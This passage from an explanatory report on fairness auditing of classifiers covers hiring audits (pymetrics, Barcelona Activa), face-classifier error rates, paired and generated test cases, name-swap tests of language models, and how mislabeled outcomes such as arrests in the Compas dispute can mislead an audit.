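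The rule's official status is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, plans to rescind them. National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Auditors can still use the calculation, whatever its legal force. Galdón-Clavell did so in Spain, where no law sets an equivalent number.

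### Combining attributes

An audit that compares men with women, and then one ethnic group with another, can miss a problem concentrated among women of one ethnic group. The classic demonstration is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial classifiers that labelled faces as male or female. Existing face datasets contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows the error rates of Microsoft's classifier.

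| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 20.8% | 6.0% | 12.9% |
| Lighter skin | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| All | 10.7% | 2.6% | 6.3% |

The classifier was about 94% accurate overall, but this figure doesn't show the differences between groups. Accuracy differed by about 8 percentage points by sex and 12 by skin type, and by almost 21 points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The classifiers from IBM and the Chinese company Face++ misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

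When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%, Face++'s to about 4%, and IBM's to about 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This suggests that public audits put pressure on the companies they name. However, part of the improvement could be specific to this set of photographs, which the companies knew about.

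Later audits mostly concern face recognition, where the system decides whether two pictures show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some ethnic groups as for others. In 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm that police used to search for suspects. At one setting, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

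### An audit of hiring classifiers for 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of hiring classifiers in use. It uses data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The data covered 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the researchers' agreement with pymetrics, the company could not veto the research.

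Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier on records of how people played. It uses at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative examples, so the classifier learns to recognise people who play like the employer's existing staff. Nobody has established that the people in the negative examples would do the job badly.

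A score above 0.5 means "recommend". On average, the classifiers don't recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections, because a position receives about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters are unlikely to read every one. The researchers couldn't see whom the employers hired.

When the team pooled all the applications, every racial group passed the four-fifths rule. The lowest selection rate was 52.5%, for Black applicants, and the highest among the four main groups was 58.3%, for White applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had found the same. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately, so the team repeated the test for each position, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

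| | Asian | Black | Hispanic or Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The 10.6% for Black applicants is 82 of 772 positions. The team left out the rest of the 1,746 positions because fewer than 30 applicants to each had reported their race. The 82 positions received a quarter of the applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the classifiers had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

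A simple example with two jobs shows how the overall figures can hide this.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

The tool fails the test by a wide margin for each job, with a z of about 4.3, but the groups' combined results are exactly equal. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Applicants rejected for the finance job don't benefit when other people succeed at the warehouse.

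Pooling jobs can also create a gap that no single job has. Suppose one job selects 60% of applicants from each group and another selects 20%. If 150 members of group A apply to the first job and 50 to the second, 100 of the 200 are selected. If 50 members of group B apply to the first job and 150 to the second, only 60 of the 200 are selected. The impact ratio for the two jobs together is 0.60 because more of group B applied to the job with the lower selection rate. An auditor who saw only the totals would wrongly attribute the gap to the classifiers.

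Even when an audit groups only similar jobs, the combined result can hide adverse impact in individual positions. Computing and mathematical jobs as a whole narrowly passed, with an impact ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, but 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position, which the official guidance on New York City's audit law does not clearly require.

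### Correcting for many tests

The more comparisons an auditor makes, the more gaps will appear by chance. If 772 positions all gave Black applicants the same chance of selection as a comparison group, about 19 of them (2.5%) would still have a z above 1.96. The number would be higher if the auditor compared Black applicants with whichever group had the highest selection rate, as the four-fifths rule requires, because the highest of several rates is partly due to luck. Also requiring a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, but not those at positions with few applicants.

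Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups really had the same chance. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the highest rank k at which

p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / m.

Results count as significant up to the highest rank whose p-value is within its corrected limit. Suppose an auditor tests five positions and gets p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.035, 0.041 and 0.30. Four are below the usual limit of 0.05, but the corrected limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first two results count as significant.

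The correction reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82. It is designed to keep false alarms to no more than about 5% of significant results on average, or around four of the 82. The 54 positions that dropped out are not necessarily fair, since some may have had too few applicants for a clear result. The team notes that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

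### What caused the gaps?

The pymetrics study does not establish why the gaps arose, as Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. The team had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were or how well the classifiers predicted performance at work. It also couldn't tell whether a less harmful classifier would have served the employers equally well. Under US law, adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't make a practice illegal by itself.

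The choice of training examples is one plausible cause of gaps between groups. If most of an employer's current staff belong to one group, and its members tend to play the games slightly differently, a classifier that looks for similar players will favour that group. To test this, an auditor would need the racial make-up of the employees used to train each classifier, and could then check whether the gaps are larger where those employees are less diverse.

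The company says it tries to remove bias from each model before release. Outside researchers that it paid examined seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained those models during training to avoid adverse impact. Some models must therefore have met the company's standard and still had adverse impact in use. The people who apply for a job may differ from the people the company tested the model on. A developer should therefore test on past applicants for the same job where possible, and repeat the audit once real applications arrive.

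### People whom every classifier rejects

The same study found a harm that comparisons between groups would not reveal. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, only about 3% would have failed every time. The team's baseline, which allows for the different rejection rates of different positions, was also significantly below the observed rate. Among people who applied to ten positions, the rate was 4%, but this was only about 20 of 522 people.

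This is partly because employers shared 42 of the models and pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days. The team compared its results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment counted callbacks and covered only entry-level jobs, and because the team had to judge which applications belonged to the same invented person.

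The team had pymetrics run 939 rejected applicants through 495 models to find out whether they could have succeeded elsewhere. Each was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the team simulated people applying to a random selection of plausible jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. An auditor of a widely used classifier can check for such correlated rejections by following individuals across employers, if the vendor's records allow it.

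### An audit of a public employment agency

At Barcelona Activa, unlike at pymetrics, people make many of the decisions. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Outcomes at the shortlisting stage were less equal.

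| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

Men and women did not differ significantly in jobs paying less than €15,000. Women's profiles also matched vacancies whose minimum salaries were €1,147 lower on average. The salary gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12. With 20 tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so it does not plausibly explain 12.

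The audit presents these results as disparities that the overall figures did not show. Averaging is only part of the reason, because the overall comparison covers hiring while the detailed ones cover shortlisting, and a gap at one stage can shrink at the next. To separate the two effects, an auditor should report the overall gap at every stage before breaking any of them down.

The auditor could not calculate a ratio for people aged 55 and over because none appeared in the data, although they make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. The agency may have failed to reach them, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records. Of the audit's checks, only comparing the people in the records with the population the service is meant for would have revealed their absence.

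The audit also can't determine how much the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates each contributed to the gaps. The data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and the agency did not record which search terms analysts used. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not give the agency or the auditor access to its matching rules.

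### Small subgroups

Combining attributes quickly produces groups too small to test. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. An audit of 2,000 people will have an average of 50 per combination, and some combinations will have fewer than ten.

A small group can still produce a clear result if the gap is large. In the Barcelona data, 285 entries belonged to candidates recorded as non-binary or of another gender. Analysts shortlisted only ten of these entries (3.5%), against 11.9% for men, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 6%, well below the men's rate. Galdón-Clavell rightly calls the finding indicative. Another reason for caution is that one candidate can have many entries. If 30 people account for all 285, the evidence is much weaker than it would be from 285 separate people, because the same person's results tend to be alike. An auditor should count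 people as well as cases and use both to calculate the margin of error.

The best remedy is to collect more cases from the small group. This is often practical before deployment, when the auditor chooses whom to test, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with their parliamentarians. Auditors can also combine data from several months, or from several positions that use the same model. A third option is a statistical model that pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average. This makes the estimates less erratic but can hide a real disadvantage in the groups with the least data. When there are only a few dozen cases, it may be more useful to read each one and find out why the person was turned down, if the reasons were recorded.

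An auditor also needs to choose the comparison group carefully. When Bommasani's team combined race with gender, 43.8% of applications from Black women and 35.4% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact on their group, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Both figures were higher than the overall one, so the increase for Black women doesn't by itself show that they are much worse off. Dividing people into more groups raises the highest selection rate, because smaller groups vary more, and this lowers every other group's impact ratio. An auditor can avoid this problem by comparing each group with a fixed reference group or with all other applicants.

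### Who should choose the groups?

The list of groups determines what an audit can find, and a developer who draws it up alone can leave out, even unintentionally, the group most likely to reveal a problem. Google's *Product Fairness Testing for Developers*, a tutorial on looking for bias in generated text, acknowledges that its list of sensitive characteristics is centred on the United States and may miss unfairness elsewhere. The racial categories in the pymetrics data follow those of the US government, although the most common city in the data is London. "Asian" in those records can cover applicants from India, China and Japan, and an average across them could hide a gap, just as an average across jobs could.

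A sensible minimum is to audit groups defined by the characteristics that the law protects where the classifier will operate. People familiar with the decision can then add others. In Barcelona, for example, staff might have pointed out that analysts could filter candidates by age. Organisations that represent the people affected may know of groups that official forms don't record, such as speakers of a dialect or people who have been out of work to care for relatives. Someone other than the developer should have the final say, because adding a group can only make the audit harder for the developer to pass.

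Each added group requires more tests and a stricter correction for multiple comparisons. To limit this, the auditor can choose a few important comparisons in advance and test them with enough people to get a clear answer. The auditor can then search the remaining combinations for unexpected gaps and treat any that appear as leads to check on fresh cases.

### Reporting the results

The audit report should give the number of people in each group and how many were selected, as well as the impact ratios, so that readers can calculate other measures and margins of error. It should also state how many comparisons the auditor made, how many people had no group recorded, and which version of the classifier was tested. It should name any groups that were too small to test. The Barcelona audit left out combinations below a minimum size, so readers can't tell which ones they were.

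An audit from one year can also give a misleading idea of another. In Barcelona, for example, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. A fall in both rates would shrink the gap even if women's chances relative to men's stayed the same. But if the two rates were equally far from the overall rate, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.87, so women's relative position probably did improve.

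## Can generated test cases find discrimination that an audit misses?

Opposite effects can cancel out in a fairness audit's averages, as the example of the two jobs showed. Suppose a bank's classifier approves men who own their homes and women who rent, and rejects everyone else. If half of the men and half of the women own their homes, the selection rate is 50% for both. Yet changing only an applicant's gender would always reverse the decision. An auditor could find this by comparing men with women separately among homeowners and among renters, but would first have to think to check housing.

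Generated test cases can expose the problem without that guess. A program generates an applicant, creates a copy that differs only in a protected attribute, and runs the classifier on both. The test oracle, the rule that decides whether a test has failed, is that the two outputs should match. The tester doesn't need correct labels, just as with the swapped group cues used to check annotators. Developers can also run these tests before they have any real applicants.

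### How Themis measures discrimination

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, presented an early program of this kind, called Themis. It estimates the causal discrimination score:

score = (possible inputs whose output changes when only the protected attribute changes) / (all possible inputs).

For the bank's classifier above, the score for gender is 100%. Most classifiers have far too many possible inputs to check, so Themis uses a sample.

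1. The tester lists the features and the values each can take, with numbers such as age grouped into ranges.
2. Themis picks a value for every feature at random and runs the classifier on the result.
3. It changes the protected attribute to each of its other values in turn, keeping everything else the same, until the output changes or no values are left.
4. After a minimum number of inputs, it calculates the share p whose output changed, and the margin of error z√(p(1 − p)/r), where r is the number of inputs so far and z depends on the confidence the tester wants. It stops once the margin is small enough.

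For 99% confidence, z is 2.58. If about 10% of inputs fail, Themis needs to test roughly 240 inputs to get the margin down to 5 percentage points. The formula is misleading when nothing fails, because p and the margin are then both zero. If 100 random inputs produce no failure, the true score could still be about 3%.

Themis can also search for combinations of attributes whose discrimination scores exceed a limit set by the tester. Any input that fails when only gender changes will also fail when Themis may change gender, race or both. So once the score for gender exceeds the limit, Themis can skip every larger set that includes gender. In the team's experiments, this cut the number of tests for causal scores by a factor of about 26 on average (geometric mean).

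Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 classifiers trained on Adult or a German credit dataset. Twelve came from methods designed to prevent discrimination. The table shows four results for classifiers trained on Adult.

| Classifier | Attribute tested | Gap in selection rates | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree designed to be fair by gender | Gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| The same decision tree | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
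| Naive Bayes designed to be fair by race | Gender | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

A comparison of selection rates would have missed the cases in the first and last rows. The two measures were close in most of the other tests. The middle rows show that a method for preventing discrimination on one attribute can leave a great deal of it on another.

A high score for several attributes together is harder to interpret. One ordinary classifier scored 0.05% for race but 98.1% for race and country of birth combined. There are many countries, and an input counts as a failure if even one combination of country and race changes the classifier's output.

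### Searching for failures

Random tests are enough to find common failures. If a share q of inputs fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random tests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For 300 tests, that chance is 95% if q = 1% but only 3% if q = 0.01%, so later researchers looked for ways to direct the search.

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) describes Aequitas, a program based on the idea that similar inputs usually get similar outputs, so failures should occur close together. Aequitas first tests random inputs. It then makes small changes to the other features of each failing input, such as raising or lowering age by one step, and learns which changes tend to produce more failures. On six classifiers, it found on average 9.6 times as many failures as random testing.

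Symbolic execution treats the features as unknowns and works out which conditions lead to each output. A solver then looks for values that meet a different set of conditions. *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) combined symbolic execution with a simple approximation of the classifier around each input. On four benchmarks, 43.9% of its test cases found discrimination, compared with 25.2% without the part that directed the search.

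*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces ADF, a method that uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each feature would change a neural network's output. Suppose a network scores a man 0.70 and an otherwise identical woman 0.62, and approves both because the threshold is 0.5. If the gradient shows that lower savings would reduce both scores, ADF can lower their savings until the scores are 0.53 and 0.45, and the network approves only the man. After finding pairs that the network treats differently, ADF uses gradients again to make small changes to each pair and find more. It found about 25 times as many failures as Aequitas, and 6.5 times as many as the symbolic method in the same time. But it needs access to the network's internals, which outside testers often lack.

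*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses the training data to estimate which other feature the protected attribute affects most strongly. If the protected attribute is age, for example, that feature might be marital status. Using this feature to guide existing testing tools improved their results in 93% of 1,296 comparisons. However, the method also counts a failure when the two people being compared differ in both features, so some of the extra failures may be due to marital status rather than age.

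None of these searches can prove that a classifier has no failures, but a constraint solver sometimes can. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) used one and certified that two of its benchmark networks had no failing pairs. It also found more failures in less time than an earlier verification tool in over 80% of cases. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) tested neural networks directly with a mix of symbolic reasoning and ordinary test runs.

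### Swapping names and dialects in CVs

For text such as a CV, testers can change words that signal a person's group. Economists have used this method to test human recruiters. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers invented CVs, and those with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level vacancies. The two profiles in each pair had the same education and work history but different names. They asked each model for a yes-or-no answer on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

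GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the White-named candidate in b = 953 pairs and just the Black-named candidate in c = 443. The gap in selection rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs with different outcomes, gives

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

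The share of pairs with different outcomes was much larger than the gap. It was 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names. Many of these differences cancelled out, so they may be due to particular names rather than race. A tester can check this by swapping two names from the same group. If that changes the decision almost as often, most of the differences are not due to race.

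Testers also need to choose names carefully, because a name can suggest age or social class as well as race and gender. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. The list came from earlier research that used voter registration and mortgage records. Men and women of the same race had the same surnames, so surnames could not explain differences between them.

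Other name-swap studies have conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one with 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured typically White women's names. It also cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical decisions, in which none of 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction. Switching between rating and ranking the applicants had effects about as large as changing their names.

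In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) show how a test's format can create apparent bias. They wrote 620 versions of 20 CVs, changing only a section on interests and community activities to suggest one of five ethnic backgrounds. When nine models had to choose between two CVs, the apparent impact ratio was 0.39, a severe failure of the four-fifths rule. But the models mostly chose whichever CV came first. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine rated at least 94% of the pairs as ties. An employer who uses forced choices should still test them, because the order of the CVs could decide who gets an interview.

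In the same study, the models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time, even though the CVs had no names and all listed the same language. They appeared to make little use of it, since the average difference between ethnic groups was less than 0.13 points out of 100 when they scored each CV separately. However, every candidate met all the mandatory requirements, and most models shortlisted everyone. A test with borderline candidates would have been more likely to find differences, for the same reason that ADF searches near the threshold.

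Testers should vary dialect as well as names, because Törnberg found opposite effects for the two. Of 19 models, 14 gave texts in African American English lower employability ratings by a statistically significant margin, and all 19 rated these texts as significantly less professional in tone. *GenFair* (2025), a method for generating text tests, may miss bias against people with rare combinations of attributes, such as elderly non-binary immigrants with low incomes.

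### Passing the test while treating groups unequally

A classifier can have a causal score of zero and still produce a large gap between groups. Suppose a bank's classifier uses applicants' postcodes but never receives their ethnicity. It approves every applicant from the north of a city and rejects everyone from the south.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the north | 80 | 30 |
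| Applicants from the south | 20 | 70 |
| Approved | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Changing an applicant's ethnicity while keeping the postcode never changes the decision, so the score for ethnicity is zero. But an ordinary audit would immediately find selection rates of 80% and 30%, an impact ratio of 0.38.

Galhotra and colleagues proved that the gap in selection rates can never exceed the causal score when all possible inputs are equally likely. Among randomly generated applicants, half of each group would live in the north, so both groups would have a selection rate of 50%. The gap here doesn't contradict the theorem, because it arises from the relationship between real people's ethnicity and postcode. Galhotra and colleagues call a gap measured on a limited set of inputs, such as real applicants, "apparent discrimination", and recommend measuring it too.

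The algorithm that used health costs in place of health needs would also have passed the paired test, because it did not use race as an input and changing a patient's recorded race could not have changed the score. If its developers had used race to correct for the lower spending on Black patients, the corrected algorithm could have failed the test while choosing patients more fairly. A developer therefore needs both paired tests and group audits, because they measure different things.

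### Changing one attribute at a time

The postcode example raises a more general objection, which is that someone of a different sex, ethnicity or age would probably differ in other ways too, because these attributes affect much of a person's life. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) argues that a tester must therefore keep fixed only the things that don't depend on the protected attribute.

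Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in a survey also called *Fairness Testing*, distinguish two definitions. Causal fairness, the one Themis uses, requires the output to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. Counterfactual fairness requires it to stay the same after everything that depends on that attribute has changed as well. Testing the second definition takes a causal model, which *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) uses in three steps. Suppose the model says that, in thousands of euros,

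savings = 10 + 5 × G + U,

where G is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and U covers everything else about the person. The classifier approves anyone with savings of at least 16.

1. An applicant from group B has savings of 14, so U must be 4.
2. The tester changes G from 0 to 1 and keeps U at 4.
3. The model gives the applicant's counterpart in group A savings of 10 + 5 + 4 = 19.

The classifier rejects the applicant and approves the counterpart, so the test fails. Themis would have kept savings at 14 for both and found no discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to summarise such results by counting switches to positive outcomes separately from switches to negative ones.

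The result depends on the accuracy of the causal model. A sensitivity analysis would show that this applicant's test fails only if belonging to group A raises savings by at least 2. The test also can't determine whether a bank may reasonably consider savings.

### Unrealistic people

A program that picks every feature independently can generate a test case for a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A classifier may respond oddly to that case, but this harms nobody because no such person exists. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) acknowledges that unrealistic pairs of test cases can cause false alarms. It suggests adding rules, such as one that nobody below a certain age is married.

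Another remedy is to start from real people. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) takes each record in a dataset and creates a counterpart with a different value for the protected attribute, so at least one member of every pair is real. *Latent Imitator* (2023) generates new people but tries to keep them close to the original data. Researchers can measure this closeness by, for instance, averaging the distance from each generated person to the nearest real one.

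Such filters can remove useful tests. If a dataset contains few older women, the filter may reject a realistic older woman as unusual, even though the classifier is particularly likely to treat her badly. Galhotra and colleagues also warn that testing only realistic inputs can hide discrimination. It seems sensible to measure how often the classifier fails on realistic people, and also to search more widely for faults that might affect people the data left out.

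### What does the number of failures mean?

A large number of failures is weak evidence of widespread harm. For age in the Adult data, ADF found 256,980 failing inputs, nearly eight times the number of people in the training set. Many were small variations on one another. Of the inputs that Aequitas generated for one classifier, 70% failed, but random sampling suggested that about 4% of all possible inputs would fail. The 70% figure mainly measures how well Aequitas finds failures.

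*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) similarly objects that these tools usually report that failures exist without measuring whether gaps between groups are statistically significant. Counting failures also treats them all alike. If a classifier scores everyone in one group slightly lower, its output changes only for people near the threshold, so the count depends on how many such people the program generated.

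Developers can still use the failing pairs to improve a classifier. Udeshi and colleagues added them to the training data and reduced the estimated share of failing inputs by 43% on average. Zhang and colleagues reported a reduction of 57% for tabular data. These figures measure the kind of failure the tools search for, so a developer would need a group audit to learn whether retraining also narrowed the gaps between groups.

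To estimate harm, a tester should take a random sample of real or realistic applicants, change the protected attribute, and count how many decisions change in each direction. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000 women, changing the recorded gender to male turns 30 rejections into acceptances and 5 acceptances into rejections. The classifier's use of gender then reduces acceptances by about 25 per 1,000 women. The total of 35 changed decisions would not show which gender benefits.

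### How practitioners test for fairness

Much of this research has not reached ordinary software teams. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports what such teams do, based on interviews with 22 people at a large South American software company in June and July 2024. The participants included nine data scientists, four testers, four designers and three programmers. They worked on four projects: translating sign language, modelling energy systems, using language models in education, and recognising faces.

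Participants improvised most of their methods. They ran repeated tests and adjusted the model after each round, checked measures such as accuracy and recall, and created artificial data for groups with few examples. One participant described changing people's shirts, positions and hands in images, which is similar to paired testing. Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, and professional testers had a limited role.

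The participants described five main obstacles:

- poor data with too few examples of some groups
- pressure to deliver quickly
- a lack of specialised tools and clear measures
- teams with little diversity or knowledge of fairness
- models whose behaviour was unpredictable and hard to explain

All of them worked for the same company, and none of the four projects was a hiring or lending system, so practice may be better where the law requires audits. Better search algorithms would do little to remove most of these obstacles. For example, a bank can't decide which pairs to test if nobody on the team knows which attributes matter.

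Easier tools could help with the third obstacle. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a fairness tester that works inside a code editor and gives a score from 0 to 100. It trains a small neural network on the developer's data and searches that network for failures, rather than the developer's own classifier. The two models may have different faults, so developers should run any failing pairs through the classifier they plan to use.

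## When do an audit's own labels and group records mislead it?

An auditor who compares error rates among real people needs correct labels and an accurate record of each person's group. If either is wrong, the audit can miss a real gap or report one that doesn't exist. A paired test needs neither, because the tester creates both versions of each person.

### Suitable people recorded as unsuitable

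Suppose two groups each contain 500 people who are suitable for a job. In group A, all the labels are right. In group B, managers recorded 100 of the suitable people as unsuitable, and the classifier rejects all 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as suitable | 500 | 400 |
| Accepted among these | 400 | 320 |
| True positive rate from the records | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Truly suitable | 500 | 500 |
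| Real true positive rate | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The auditor reports equal rates. The real rate in group B depends on what the classifier does with the 100 hidden people. If it accepted 80 of them, the rate would be 0.80 after all, and if it accepted every one, 0.84. In general, if the classifier accepts a of the n people recorded as suitable, and h other suitable people have the wrong label, then

a / (n + h) ≤ real true positive rate ≤ (a + h) / (n + h).

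A classifier trained on the same managers' labels has probably learned to reject people like the hidden ones, so the lower end is more plausible.

Nobody knows h, but the auditor can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, 58 hidden people, all rejected, would be enough to open a gap of more than 10 percentage points (320 / 458 = 0.699). Those 58 people would be about one in eight of group B's suitable people. Someone who knows how the managers work can then judge whether that many errors are likely.

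### Arrests in place of crimes

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for tools that predict reoffending. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only whom the police arrested again. The limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major cause of racial differences in arrests for violent crime, but it probably is for drug crime. In American surveys, white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so.

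The team assumed that some share of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, and that the records for Black defendants were accurate. The second assumption is only for simplicity, since that share can also stand for how much more often white offenders escape arrest than Black offenders. The team worked out the best and worst cases for each fairness measure without assuming which white defendants were the uncaught reoffenders.

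They first applied this to the dispute over Compas, where a popular reply to critics was that unequal false positive rates merely reflect different rates of reoffending. If the real rates were equal, so that 12% of white defendants (the difference between the recorded rates) were hidden reoffenders, the gaps in error rates would grow for most ways of distributing those hidden reoffenders. The recorded false positive rate for white defendants was 23%, and the real one could then be anywhere from about 4% to 29%. Even 29% is well below the rate for Black defendants, which was nearly twice the recorded white rate.

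The defence of Compas rested partly on calibration, and that finding was fragile. Compas passed one standard test, but it could fail if 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, and at about 7% it would fail regardless of which defendants they were. Another test compares rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels. In the worst case, where all the hidden reoffenders had a score of 8, 20 of them were enough to make Compas fail. With the hidden share of reoffenders capped at 10% for each score, 30 were still enough.

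Reoffending that goes unrecorded can also produce a false finding of bias. A risk score built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but that bias could disappear if 1,001 of 14,553 white reoffenders (6.9%) had escaped arrest. Adjusting the score to match the arrest records might then widen the racial gap in sentencing without justification.

The ranges are often too wide to support a conclusion. With 12% of white defendants hidden, the AUC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84, compared with 0.69 in the records. An auditor can narrow the range by assuming, for example, that every white reoffender has the same chance of escaping arrest, but the result then depends on that assumption being right. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which reproduced the team's limits by computer, warns that sensitivity analysis with unrealistic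 assumptions can give "a false sense of security".

### Test labels from a related model

Labels can also mislead an auditor when they agree too closely with the classifier. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) audited models that outline the bones and discs of the neck on MRI scans. A radiologist had checked the outlines for about 40% of the 1,254 scans in the dataset. A model trained on those outlines had produced the rest, which nobody had reviewed.

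The team trained a model on both expert and machine labels and ran it on 76 test scans with expert outlines. They then trained a second model on expert labels alone and used its outlines of the same scans as a stand-in for the dataset's machine labels. They scored the first model's predictions against both sets of outlines using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas.

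| | Expert labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.897 | 0.973 |
| Largest gap between age groups | 2.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Standard deviation within age groups | 5.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Statistically significant gaps, out of 63 tests | 0 | 11 |

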